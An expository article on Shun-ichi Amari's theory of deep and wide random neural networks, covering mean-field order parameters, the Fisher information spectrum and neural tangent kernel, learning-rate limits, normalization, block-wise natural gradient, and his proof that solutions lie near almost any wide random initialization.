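# Shun-ichi Amari's theory of deep and wide random networks

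## Why did Amari study networks with random weights?

Shun-ichi Amari (born 1936) is a Japanese mathematical engineer who has worked on artificial neural networks since the 1960s. He also founded information geometry, which applies differential geometry to families of probability distributions. The citation for his 2025 Kyoto Prize covers both fields (Kyoto Prize, *Shun-ichi Amari*, 2025). Amari first studied networks with random connection strengths around 1970, and he returned to the subject between 2018 and 2021 with Ryo Karakida, Shotaro Akaho and Masafumi Oizumi. They found that most changes to a large random network's parameters barely affect its outputs, while a few affect them very strongly. Amari also gave a short proof that parameters fitting any fixed set of examples lie close to almost any random starting point.

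Amari studied random networks partly for a practical reason. They do nothing useful themselves, but engineers start training from random weights, so every trained network begins as a random one. The other reason is mathematical. A large random network obeys simple laws that a small or trained one does not, for much the same reason that a gas has a definite pressure even though nobody can track its molecules.

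### Layers, weights and training

A layered network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers xⱼ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and applies a fixed function φ to the sum:

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, zᵢ = φ(uᵢ)

The result zᵢ goes on to the next layer. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the width M is the number of neurons in each. L is the number of layers, C the number of outputs, and P the number of parameters, counting all weights and biases. P grows quickly with width. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons that takes input from another 1,000 has 1,001,000 parameters.

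Training uses N examples, each an input x with a desired output y. If a network with parameters θ outputs f(x, θ), its squared error is ½Σ(y − f(x, θ))², summed over the examples. Gradient descent reduces this error step by step. The derivative of the error with respect to each parameter gives the direction in which to change that parameter, and the learning rate η scales the change. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example, or a small batch, at each step.

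Amari was among the first to propose this method for networks with several layers, in a 1967 paper. In the JST interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, he recalls that the perceptron, a learning machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, had neurons that were either on or off, and that only its last layer learned. Amari's group got around this by letting the neurons take continuous values. A small change in any weight then produced a small change in the output, so they could differentiate the output with respect to the weights, and the middle layers could learn too.

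### What averaging does to a random layer

In a random network, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/M, where M is the number of inputs to each neuron. Dividing by M keeps a neuron's weighted sum of order 1 however wide the layer is, because the sum has M terms with random signs and a typical weight has size about 1/√M.

Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, set out what follows for one layer. Hold the incoming numbers xⱼ fixed. Each uᵢ is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian itself, with mean 0 and variance

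τ² = σ²A + σ_b², where A = (1/M)Σⱼxⱼ²

and σ_b² is the variance of the biases. The individual inputs have dropped out, and only their mean square A still matters. Since every neuron has its own weights, the M values uᵢ are independent draws from one distribution. The mean square of the layer's outputs is therefore an average of M independent draws of φ(u)², and by the law of large numbers it comes close to the expected value of φ(u)² when M is large. That expected value depends on τ alone, hence on A alone. So the mean square activity of one layer fixes that of the next, and one can go through the whole network without knowing a single weight.

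For ReLU neurons with σ² = 2, no biases and A = 1, τ² = 2. Half the neurons receive a negative sum and output 0, so the expected mean square is τ²/2 = 1, and activity stays constant on average from layer to layer. Across random draws of the weights, the mean square varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.22 at width 100 and 0.022 at width 10,000. With σ² = 1, the activity halves on average at every layer and falls below a thousandth of its starting value after ten layers.

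Physicists call layer-wide quantities like A order parameters, and replacing sums over many random units with expected values is called the mean-field approach. Another order parameter describes what happens to a small difference between two inputs. Each layer multiplies the squared length of this difference by a factor χ, equal to σ² times the expected value of φ′(u)², where φ′ is the slope of φ. Over fifty layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer increases the squared length more than a hundredfold, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about half a per cent of its original value. When χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, meaning that nearly identical inputs end up far apart. Amari and colleagues concentrated on networks in which the product of the factors over all layers is near 1.

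The formula for χ treats the slope φ′(u) as independent of the weights, although u is a sum over them. Each weight contributes only about 1/√M of u, so the resulting error shrinks as the network widens. Training poses a more serious problem because gradient descent adjusts the weights to the data. They are then no longer independent draws, and the averaging argument does not guarantee that the same laws still hold.

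### The Jacobian and its two matrices

Studying learning requires knowing how a network's outputs change with its parameters. For a network with one output, the Jacobian J is a table with a row for each of the P parameters and a column for each of the N training examples. Each entry is the derivative of the output on that example with respect to that parameter. The Fisher information matrix F = JJᵀ/N has a row and a column for each parameter, and the neural tangent kernel K = JᵀJ has a row and a column for each example. In his 2020 lecture slides *数理工学から見たICT* ("ICT from the viewpoint of mathematical engineering"), Amari presents the two matrices side by side as products of the same table.

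A toy case fits on a few lines. Three hidden neurons feed one output through weights v₁, v₂ and v₃, and only these three weights can change. On the first training example the hidden neurons put out 1, 2 and 2, and on the second 2, 1 and 2. The output is v₁ times the first neuron's value plus v₂ times the second's plus v₃ times the third's, so its derivatives are simply those values:

```
J = | 1  2 |     F = | 2.5  2    3 |     K = | 9  8 |
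    | 2  1 |         | 2    2.5  3 |         | 8  9 |
    | 2  2 |         | 3    3    4 |
```

A small parameter change Δθ shifts the two outputs by JᵀΔθ, and the mean square of those shifts is ΔθᵀFΔθ. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors, F acts as multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue. A step of length 0.1 along each of the three gives:

| Direction in (v₁, v₂, v₃) | Eigenvalue of F | Shift of the two outputs |
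|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 4) | 8.5 | +0.29 and +0.29 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | +0.07 and −0.07 |
| (2, 2, −3) | 0 | none |

Each eigenvalue of F thus measures how sensitive the outputs are to parameter changes in a particular direction. A slight change in a direction with a large eigenvalue changes the outputs considerably, while even a large change in a direction with an eigenvalue near zero can leave the outputs on the training set almost the same. In the last row, all three weights change and their effects cancel. A one-output network with more parameters than training examples always has directions like this.

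K has eigenvalues 17 and 1, which are the non-zero eigenvalues of F multiplied by N = 2. We can use K to follow the training errors. If e is the list of errors on the examples, one step of gradient descent turns e into e − ηKe. With η = 0.05, each step shrinks the part of the error that both examples share to 15 per cent of its size, and the part in which they differ to 95 per cent. After ten steps the shared part is almost gone, but about 60 per cent of the other part remains, so the smaller eigenvalue determines how long training takes. Raising η can shorten training, but the larger eigenvalue limits η to 2/17, or about 0.12, above which the shared part grows at every step.

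Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the name neural tangent kernel in 2018. In the toy case, K never changes because the output is linear in the three weights. If the hidden neurons' weights were also trained, J would change during training, and so would K.

### Why F counts as a distance

The Fisher information comes from statistics, where it measures how much data can tell us about the parameters of a probability distribution. To apply it to a network, Amari and colleagues treat the desired output y as the network's output f plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each setting of the parameters θ then defines a probability distribution of y for each input x. The Fisher information matrix is the average, over noise and inputs, of the products of the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to θ. Averaging over the Gaussian noise leaves only products of derivatives of f, and averaging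 those over the N training inputs gives JJᵀ/N.

Information geometry treats ds² = ΔθᵀFΔθ as the squared distance between the settings θ and θ + Δθ. Two settings are close if data generated by one would be hard to tell from data generated by the other, however much their parameters differ numerically. Similarly, one degree of longitude is a long walk at the equator and a short one near the pole, so a difference in degrees alone does not give the distance. In the toy network, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, −3) covers an ordinary distance of about 4.1 but a Fisher distance of 0. A true distance cannot be zero between two different points, but in wide networks with small training sets the Fisher distance is zero along a great many directions.

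Amari used this geometry in 1998 to develop the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F. The resulting step is the steepest as measured by Fisher distance, and it helps training get past plateaus where ordinary gradient descent slows down. But for a network with a million parameters, F has a trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert in practice.

One reason Amari returned to random weights was that they might give the Fisher information matrix F a structure simple enough to derive a usable inverse by hand. Amari and colleagues found that the entries of F linking different neurons are only of order 1/√M, and proposed a natural gradient method that drops them. They claimed a justification only for random networks, but expected the method to work on networks in training too, because Yann Ollivier and a co-worker had earlier obtained good results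 with a similar approximation.

### From statistical neurodynamics to the papers of 2018–2021

The averaging argument predates its use on deep networks by about half a century. Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network*, traces it to work by L. I. Rozonoer in 1969 and to his own papers of the early 1970s, under the name statistical neurodynamics. These papers modelled brain tissue as networks that feed their output back into themselves. Amari considered all the networks that a given random recipe could produce, and looked for a rule for calculating their average activity at the next moment from their current average. His lecture slides describe the resulting large-scale behaviour as common to almost all of these networks. In a later talk, *AIの歴史、現状、未来文明の展望* ("AI: history, present state and the outlook for future civilisation"),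 Amari (2026) says the behaviours he found in 1971 included oscillation and several stable levels of activity in a single network.

Feedback made this theory harder than the later theory of layered networks. A network with feedback reuses the same weights at every moment, so its activity soon depends on them, and the two may not be independent as the theory assumes. A layered network avoids this problem because each layer has new random weights. According to the Kyoto Prize citation, a 1972 paper from this period influenced work on recurrent networks and, eventually, the theory of deep learning.

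That second influence came more than forty years later. In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues applied the mean-field approach to deep layered networks, following signals forward, and found the chaotic regime. The same year, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues followed the error signals that training sends backward through the layers and showed that chaos limits how well training can work. Both the backward signals and J are made of derivatives of the output. Amari's slides credit Karakida with the idea of using this link to study the eigenvalues of F.

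Several papers came out of this work. In 2018, Amari, Karakida and Oizumi wrote a paper on the natural gradient and a companion on the forward passage of signals. That same year, Karakida, Akaho and Amari wrote the first analysis of how the eigenvalues of F are distributed in a random deep network. They followed it with a paper on normalization methods in 2019 and one on variants of the matrix in 2021. Amari wrote the 2020 paper alone. It gives a geometric proof about solutions near random starting points, which he presented as an elementary proof of a result that others had already proved with more advanced mathematics.

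Amari's public remarks about AI also reflect his wish for explanations that people can follow. In October 2026 a Taiwanese journalist, Wu (吳, 2026), in *日本AI發展避開規模戰 甘利俊一倡「理論」為核心* ("Japan's AI avoids the battle of scale: Shun-ichi Amari puts theory at the core"), reported his view that technique has advanced faster than theory and that developers succeed by adding parameters without knowing why this works. He therefore argues that Japan should work on theory rather than compete with richer countries on data and computing power. Wu does not name an interview or speech as the source, but the remarks fit Amari's 2026 slides, where he says that theory lags behind deep learning and calls the scaling law, the steady improvement of models with size, a rule of thumb. He gave Japan much the same advice in the 2020 lecture, where he also predicted that the AI boom would end, which has not happened so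 far.

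## What does the Fisher information of a wide random network look like?

Most eigenvalues of a wide random network's Fisher information matrix F are close to zero, but the largest grow in proportion to the width. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) derives both facts from a few order parameters, without computing F itself.

### Order parameters in both directions

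The derivative of an output f with respect to a weight is a product of two numbers:

∂f/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activity that enters through the weight, and δᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to uᵢ, the weighted sum of the receiving neuron. A forward pass through the network gives every xⱼ, and a backward pass from the output gives every δᵢ. The theory follows two quantities in each direction, one for a single training example and one for a pair of different examples s and t:

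| | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | A, the mean of xⱼ² over a layer | R, the mean of xⱼ(s)xⱼ(t) |
| Backward | B, the sum of δᵢ² over a layer | S, the sum of δᵢ(s)δᵢ(t) |

A follows the rule given earlier for mean square activity. R follows the same rule, except that the expected value of φ(u(s))φ(u(t)) replaces that of φ(u)². B is computed backward from the output layer, where it equals 1, and each layer multiplies it by χ, the factor by which that layer stretches small differences in the forward pass. S follows the same rule as B, except that the product of the slopes at the two examples, φ′(u(s))φ′(u(t)), replaces φ′(u)².

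Two constants combine these quantities. If the input and all hidden layers have width M, and the subscript 0 stands for the input, they are

κ1 = (B₁A₀ + B₂A₁ + … + B_L A_{L−1}) / (L − 1)

κ2 = (S₁R₀ + S₂R₁ + … + S_L R_{L−1}) / (L − 1)

Each column of the Jacobian J is the gradient for one example. Its squared length is (L − 1)κ1M, and the inner product of the gradients for two examples is (L − 1)κ2M, so κ2/κ1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If this cosine is positive, all the gradients have a positive component along a common direction, and a step in that direction moves the outputs on all examples together.

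### How the eigenvalues depend on width

The eigenvalues of F add up to the average squared length of the gradients. A network with layers of equal width has about (L − 1)M² parameters, so the mean eigenvalue is κ1/M with one output and Cκ1/M with C outputs.

To find the largest, Karakida and colleagues used the N-by-N matrix K/N, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For one output, its diagonal entries all approach (L − 1)κ1M/N and its other entries (L − 1)κ2M/N. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of any such matrix, and its eigenvalue is the sum of a row:

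λmax = (L − 1)M[κ1/N + (1 − 1/N)κ2]

The other N − 1 eigenvalues are all (L − 1)(κ1 − κ2)M/N. The second moment, or mean of the squared eigenvalues, is C(L − 1)[κ1²/N + (1 − 1/N)κ2²], which does not depend on M. Doubling the width therefore halves the mean eigenvalue and doubles the largest one.

The word "universal" in the paper's title means that the same formulas hold for any number of layers and for sigmoid-like activation functions as well as ReLU, with only κ1 and κ2 changing. But the theory assumes fully connected layers, independent standard Gaussian inputs, and a fixed C. If C grows with M, the mean eigenvalue no longer shrinks, and the largest can be anywhere from order M to order M².

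The formulas also exclude centred networks, which have no biases and an activation function, such as tanh, that averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Positive and negative activities cancel, so R is 0 in every layer and κ2 = 0. Only the term (L − 1)κ1M/N remains, and it stops growing if N grows along with M. A ReLU network is never centred, because its activities are never negative.

The rules for B and S also assume that the backward pass uses fresh random weights, although it actually uses the same weights as the forward pass. Earlier researchers had justified this assumption only by its agreement with experiments. In 2019 Greg Yang proved that the rules hold without it if the slope of φ grows no faster than a polynomial, as Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) report in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*.

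Karakida and colleagues checked the formulas on random three-layer networks with tanh, ReLU or linear neurons, using 100 networks of each type and 100 examples. All three statistics matched the theory closely in wide networks, and the mean matched even in narrow ones.

### A worked example

This example uses N = 100 examples and a ReLU network with L = 3, M = 1,000, weight variance factor σ² = 2, no biases and one output. The network has about two million parameters. With σ² = 2, A and χ are both 1 in every layer, so B is also 1 and κ1 = 3/2.

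The inputs are unrelated, so R₀ = 0. ReLU outputs are never negative, however, so their products have a positive average, and the overlap rises to R₁ = 0.318 and R₂ = 0.494. Going backward, S₃ = 1, S₂ = 0.603 and S₁ = 0.302. This gives

κ2 = (0.302 × 0 + 0.603 × 0.318 + 1 × 0.494)/2 = 0.343

The angle between the gradients of two examples is about 77 degrees. That is not far from a right angle, but with 100 examples the common part adds up:

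| | M = 1,000 | M = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean eigenvalue | 0.0015 | 0.00075 |
| Second moment | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 709 | 1,418 |
| Each of the other 99 non-zero eigenvalues | 23 | 46 |

As a check, 709 + 99 × 23.1 is about 3,000, which is also two million times 0.0015. In an actual network, the 99 smaller values scatter around 23 because the formula leaves out terms that matter less as the width grows.

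The parameter vector has a length of about 63. A step of 0.1 in the most sensitive direction shifts the outputs by about 2.7, nearly twice their typical size of 1.4. The same step in a random direction shifts them by about 0.004.

Part of this flatness comes from the limited number of examples. With one output and 100 examples, F has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the weights are. More examples would still not make most directions sensitive. The eigenvalues would still add up to 3,000, so at most 3,000 of them, or 0.15 per cent, could reach 1. The largest eigenvalue would settle at 686.

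### The limit on the learning rate

Suppose that training has come close to parameters θ* that fit every example exactly. If the squared error is averaged over the examples, its gradient there is F times the displacement from θ*. Many training methods also use momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to each new one. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the displacement d then follows

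dₜ₊₁ = (1 + μ − ηλ)dₜ − μdₜ₋₁

Trying dₜ = rᵗ gives r² − (1 + μ − ηλ)r + μ = 0. The displacement dies out if both solutions for r are smaller than 1 in size. As η rises, this first fails at r = −1, where each step carries the parameters past θ* to an equal distance on the other side. Setting r = −1 gives ηλ = 2(1 + μ). The largest eigenvalue reaches this point first, so training can converge to θ* only if

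η < 2(1 + μ)/λmax

In the worked example, the learning rate limit is 0.0028 without momentum and 0.0054 with μ = 0.9. A network twice as wide needs a learning rate half as large.

Karakida and colleagues tested this by training four-layer networks with ten outputs at many combinations of width and learning rate. In the artificial task, a second random network generated the target outputs for 100 Gaussian inputs, which guaranteed that an exact solution with random weights existed. After 100 steps with μ = 0.9, the error had exploded at learning rates above the predicted limit. It also exploded at some rates below the limit, but less often in wider networks.

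They then trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), making a single pass through 50,000 images in batches of 500 in each run. The limit again matched well, although they calculated it from the starting weights and the solution for real images need not resemble a random network. They suggested that the weights of wide networks may change so little in training that the difference hardly matters. A single pass can show whether training diverges early, but it gives little evidence about the eigenvalues near the final solution, which may differ from those at the start.

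### Subtracting the mean output

Since the largest eigenvalue forces small training steps, Karakida, Akaho and Amari looked for a way to remove it. Karakida and colleagues first showed that the C largest eigenvalues correspond to the average gradients of the C outputs over the training set. Subtracting each output's mean over the training examples makes the average gradient of the new output zero, so these large eigenvalues should disappear.

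In the worked example, the subtraction reduces the eigenvalue of 709 to 0 and leaves the others at about 23. These still grow with the width M if N stays at 100. If N grows in proportion to M, the new maximum should theoretically be between order 1 and order √M. In experiments with N = M, it stayed at order 1. In training runs with 1,000 examples, the highest workable learning rate no longer depended on the width.

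Batch normalization, a standard technique, includes this subtraction. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean over the examples and divides by the standard deviation. In the last layer, the subtraction alone removes the outliers, and the division just rescales the remaining eigenvalues. Normalizing only the hidden layers does not remove the outliers in ReLU networks, because the activities that reach the last layer are still never negative and still overlap. Layer normalization does not remove them either, because it subtracts the mean over a layer's neurons separately for each example, which leaves the average over examples in place. The analysis takes means over the whole training set, whereas batch normalization in practice uses small batches.

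### Classification and later work on the spectrum

Classifiers usually pass their C outputs through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. F then contains an extra factor that depends on those probabilities. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) proved that the C largest eigenvalues are still of order M, but that softmax spreads them out, whereas without it they coincide in the limit of large width. In tanh networks with ten classes and a width of 1,000, the ten largest eigenvalues formed a long tail beyond the rest. This fits earlier measurements by Vardan Papyan, who had found about as many outliers as classes.

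Kühn and Rosenow found the same kind of outlier in a trained network in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026). They studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. For squared error, it equals F where the network fits every example. Their three-layer ReLU network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had nine outliers, which they attribute to the average gradient. They count nine rather than ten because adding the same number to all ten outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

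Kühn and Rosenow also offer a reason for the many tiny eigenvalues. In a network with linear neurons, rotating the weights into a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the weights out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. Every such direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. ReLU neurons break this symmetry only weakly, so these eigenvalues rise slightly. In a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero for linear neurons. With ReLU, most of those 400 become small but non-zero, and three large outliers appear. This explanation does not depend on having few examples, so it also accounts for the flatness that counting examples does not explain.

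The mean, second moment and maximum give little information about how the remaining eigenvalues are arranged. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) derives the leading groups for a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs in which only the output weights learn, assuming unlimited Gaussian examples. The largest eigenvalue is about (2d + 1)/(4π), or 159 for d = 1,000. Its eigenvector corresponds to the length of the input vector. That length hardly varies between high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, so this is again a direction that moves all outputs together. Next come d eigenvalues of 1/4, one for each input coordinate, and then about d²/2 much smaller ones. According to *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2025), these three groups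 make up 97.7 per cent of the sum of all eigenvalues, however many parameters the network has.

Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, derived the whole eigenvalue distribution for a two-layer network when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. Both exact calculations are for two-layer networks, whereas the 2019 formulas cover any depth but give only summary statistics.

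### Blocks of F and the natural gradient

Karakida and colleagues point out that because the natural gradient evens out the sensitivities, its learning-rate limit would be 2(1 + μ) at any width. But inverting F turns eigenvalues near zero into very large ones, and F has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero. Practical methods therefore add a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting, which is called damping. They also replace F with a matrix that takes less computation to invert.

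Amari and colleagues proposed replacing F with a matrix that keeps only one block of it for each neuron, covering that neuron's own weights and bias. If the neuron's inputs are independent and Gaussian with mean 0, the block is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a correction that involves only the weight vector and the bias. They inverted it by hand, so a natural gradient step takes little more computation than an ordinary one. ReLU activities do not have mean 0, so they recommended a type of residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, with fixed random weights that restore the zero mean. The paper contains no experiments with the method.

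The same authors warn that the entries of F outside the blocks, though individually small, produce the long tail of large eigenvalues. In the worked example, the eigenvalues of a single neuron's block in the second hidden layer add up to 1 on average, but the layer as a whole has an eigenvalue of about 200, which comes from the many small entries that link different neurons. The output neuron's block, however, has an eigenvalue of about 499 on its own, so dropping the links between neurons does not remove every outlier. Karakida and colleagues similarly found eigenvalues of order M within the blocks for whole layers, and concluded that methods using those blocks still need damping.

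Amari and colleagues add that the inverse of the simplified matrix is not a good approximation to the inverse of F. For example, a matrix with 10,000 rows, 1 on the diagonal and 0.01 everywhere else looks almost diagonal, but its largest eigenvalue is about 101. Dropping the small entries before inverting makes the step about 101 times too long along the corresponding eigenvector. A block-wise natural gradient can therefore correct for differences in scale within each neuron, but it misses sensitive directions that span many neurons, which are among those that limit the learning rate.

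The block structure also depends on the number of outputs. The proof by Amari and colleagues averages over a wide output layer, although their text allows a single output. With one output, the entries inside a hidden neuron's block are about as small as those between neurons, so the blocks do not stand out. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for the Hessian of networks with one hidden layer, random weights and C outputs. The size of the entries between neurons, relative to those within the blocks, shrinks as 1/√C in the hidden layer and as 1/C in the output layer. Language models have an output for each of up to 128,000 vocabulary items, so they are better candidates for block-wise methods than a network with one output.

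## Why does a solution lie near almost any wide random network?

In a wide random network, moving the weights a short way in a sensitive direction changes the outputs a lot. For any fixed training set, one short step from the random starting weights can therefore correct every output if the network is wide enough. Amari credits this discovery to Jacot and colleagues. He published his own, simpler proof in *Neural Computation* in August 2020.

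The theorem concerns a network with random starting parameters θ₀ and N training examples whose inputs are random and whose desired outputs are below some fixed bound. With a probability that tends to 1 as the width M grows, some parameters θ* fit all N examples, and the distance between θ* and θ₀ tends to 0.

N stays fixed while M grows. The "target function" in the paper's title is only the list of N desired outputs, so the theorem does not cover the network's behaviour on other inputs. The outputs can take any values within the bound. If the examples are photographs labelled +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, there is a solution near θ₀ that gives the correct labels and another that gives labels chosen by tossing a coin.

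### The proof with frozen hidden weights

Amari begins with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random values, so that only the output weights v can change. The outputs on the training set are then Jᵀv, as in the three-neuron toy network. If e is the list of initial errors, a correction Δv has to satisfy JᵀΔv = e. This gives N equations for M unknowns, and the shortest solution is

Δv = JK⁻¹e

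Δv is a solution because JᵀJ = K. Any other solution is Δv plus a nonzero vector n with Jᵀn = 0. Since n is perpendicular to every column of J, and therefore to Δv, adding it makes the correction longer.

In the toy network, the shortest way to raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged is to change the weights by (−7, 10, 2)/17, a step of length 0.73. If we replace each neuron with 100 copies of itself, each copy needs only a hundredth of the change, K becomes 100 times as large, and the step's length falls to 0.073.

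A random layer does not consist of copies, but averaging has the same effect. Each entry of K is a sum over M neurons of the product of a neuron's outputs on two examples. By the law of large numbers, K/M approaches a fixed matrix. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K/M, the squared length of the correction, eᵀK⁻¹e, is at most |e|²/(λM), so

|Δv| ≤ |e|/√(λM)

The starting vector v₀ has M entries of variance 1/M, and its length stays close to 1.

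For a numerical example, take two inputs of equal length at an angle of 40 degrees, and ReLU neurons without biases whose weighted sums have variance 1. K/M approaches a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. For an error of length 2, the shortest correction is:

| Width M | Length of v₀ | Correction if the two errors are equal | Correction if they are opposite |
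|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 |

Opposite errors need a longer correction because the two inputs are similar, and most weight changes move both outputs the same way.

Such a short correction can cancel the outputs produced by a vector of length 1 because its signs fit the neurons' activities. Its contributions add up, so changes of about 1/M per weight are enough. The starting weights have random signs, so most of their contributions cancel one another, and each weight must be about 1/√M in size for the output to reach order 1.

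The solution is near only in ordinary distance. The squared Fisher distance equals the mean square shift of the outputs, |e|²/N, which is 2 in this example at any width. Ordinary distance also depends on how one scales the weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, use weights of order 1 and divide by √M in the network's formula. The correction then has a length of order 1 at any width, and they object to calling it small. But the starting vector has a length of about √M, so the correction's length relative to it still falls as 1/√M.

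### The picture on a sphere

Amari also explains the result geometrically. Since |v₀| is close to 1, v₀ is practically a random point on the unit sphere in M dimensions. The columns of J span an N-dimensional subspace S. Changing v₀ in a direction perpendicular to S leaves the training outputs the same, so the projection of v₀ onto S determines them.

This projection is short. The squares of the M coordinates of v₀ add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square averages 1/M. Along any N perpendicular axes, the squares add up to about N/M, so the projection has a length of about √(N/M). With N = 4 and M = 10,000, that length is 0.02, and the part of v₀ perpendicular to S has a length of 0.9998.

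In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. In three dimensions, by contrast, slices of a globe with equal thickness have equal surface area, so a random point is equally likely to be at any height. In M dimensions, the surface area of a thin slice at height z is proportional to (1 − z²) to the power (M − 3)/2, which is close to exp(−Mz²/2) when M is large. With M = 10,000, a slice at height 0.05 has less than four millionths of the area of an equally thin slice at the equator. Amari uses this slicing argument to show that the projection onto S follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/M in each direction.

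All exact solutions have the same projection onto S, v* = JK⁻¹f*, where f* is the list of desired outputs. The length of v* is also of order 1/√M, by the same argument as for Δv. The solutions form a flat set of M − N dimensions that passes through v*, and so passes close to the centre of the sphere. Almost every point on the sphere also has a projection onto S close to the centre, so almost every point lies near this set.

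Gradient descent makes the shortest correction. Each gradient is a combination of the columns of J, so no step changes the component of v₀ perpendicular to S. Training that reaches an exact fit therefore ends at v₀ + JK⁻¹e. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived a formula for the correction at every moment of training, and it approaches JK⁻¹e as training continues.

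The nearest solution is longer than the shortest one, v*, because it includes a long component that has no effect on the training outputs but does affect the outputs on new inputs. Amari points out that a decay term, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, would remove this component. He expected v* to give the smallest error on new examples, but did not prove it. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) gives related support. It attributes good performance on new examples in linearized two-layer networks partly to gradient descent converging to the fit with the smallest norm.

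### Training all the layers

When all layers can learn, the outputs are no longer linear in the parameters. Amari approximates the change in the outputs by JᵀΔθ, where J now has a row for every parameter, and the shortest correction is again JK⁻¹e. K is now the sum of one matrix per layer. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so training more layers can only raise the smallest eigenvalue of K and shorten the correction. The output weights alone make K grow in proportion to M.

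In the earlier example of a three-layer ReLU network, with M = 1,000 and N = 100, all but one of the non-zero eigenvalues of F are about 23, so those of K are about 2,300. If the desired outputs are +1 and −1, the errors have a combined length of about 17, and the correction has a length of roughly 0.36, compared with 63 for the starting vector.

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps of gradient descent and measured how far the weights moved. As a fraction of their initial size, the change in the output weights fell as 1/√M, and the change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/M. Both rates follow from the argument, in which the correction is of order 1/√M. The output weights have length 1, so they change by a fraction of order 1/√M, while a hidden layer's weights have length about √M, so they change by a fraction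 of only about 1/M.

### Two gaps in the proof

The correction shrinks only if the smallest eigenvalue of K grows in proportion to M. Amari shows that K/M approaches a fixed matrix, but this matrix must also have no zero eigenvalue. It has a zero eigenvalue if two training inputs are identical or, in a ReLU network without biases, if one input is twice another. In the second case, the output doubles too, so no weights can give both inputs the output 1. Similar inputs make the correction longer. If the angle between the two inputs in the numerical example is 8 degrees instead of 40, λ falls from 0.1 to 0.0047, and the correction at M = 10,000 can reach 0.29. Random inputs are unlikely to be this similar when N is small, but real data sets often contain near-duplicates.

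The other gap is that Amari assumes the linear approximation holds because Δθ is small. J could still change considerably over a short step if the second derivatives of the output were large. Liu and colleagues showed that, for smooth activation functions and weights of order 1, the largest eigenvalue of the output's matrix of second derivatives shrinks as 1/√M as the network widens, while the gradient of the output stays of order 1.

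The reason is easiest to see in a network with one input, one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Each hidden neuron adds its own term to the output, so changing one neuron's weight does not affect the output's derivative with respect to another neuron's weight. The matrix of second derivatives is therefore diagonal, and each entry contains the factor 1/√M.

Liu and colleagues also found that the linear approximation fails if the output neuron applies a non-linear function or, in general, if one layer stays narrow. Gradient descent can still reach an exact fit in some such networks, so an exact fit does not require the approximation to hold.

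*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) gives an argument that allows J to change. Let μ be the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start, and suppose that J changes by at most β per unit of distance. Within a distance of μ/(2β), the smallest eigenvalue stays at least a quarter of its initial value. The gradient is therefore zero in this region only where all the errors are zero, so training cannot get stuck there with errors remaining. If the initial error is small enough compared with μ, the whole training path stays within this distance and ends at an exact solution.

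### How wide the network must be

Amari warns that his theory fails once N exceeds order √M, or about 100 examples for 10,000 neurons. This limit arises because each entry of JK⁻¹e is a sum of N² terms of order 1/M, so it could be as large as N²/M.

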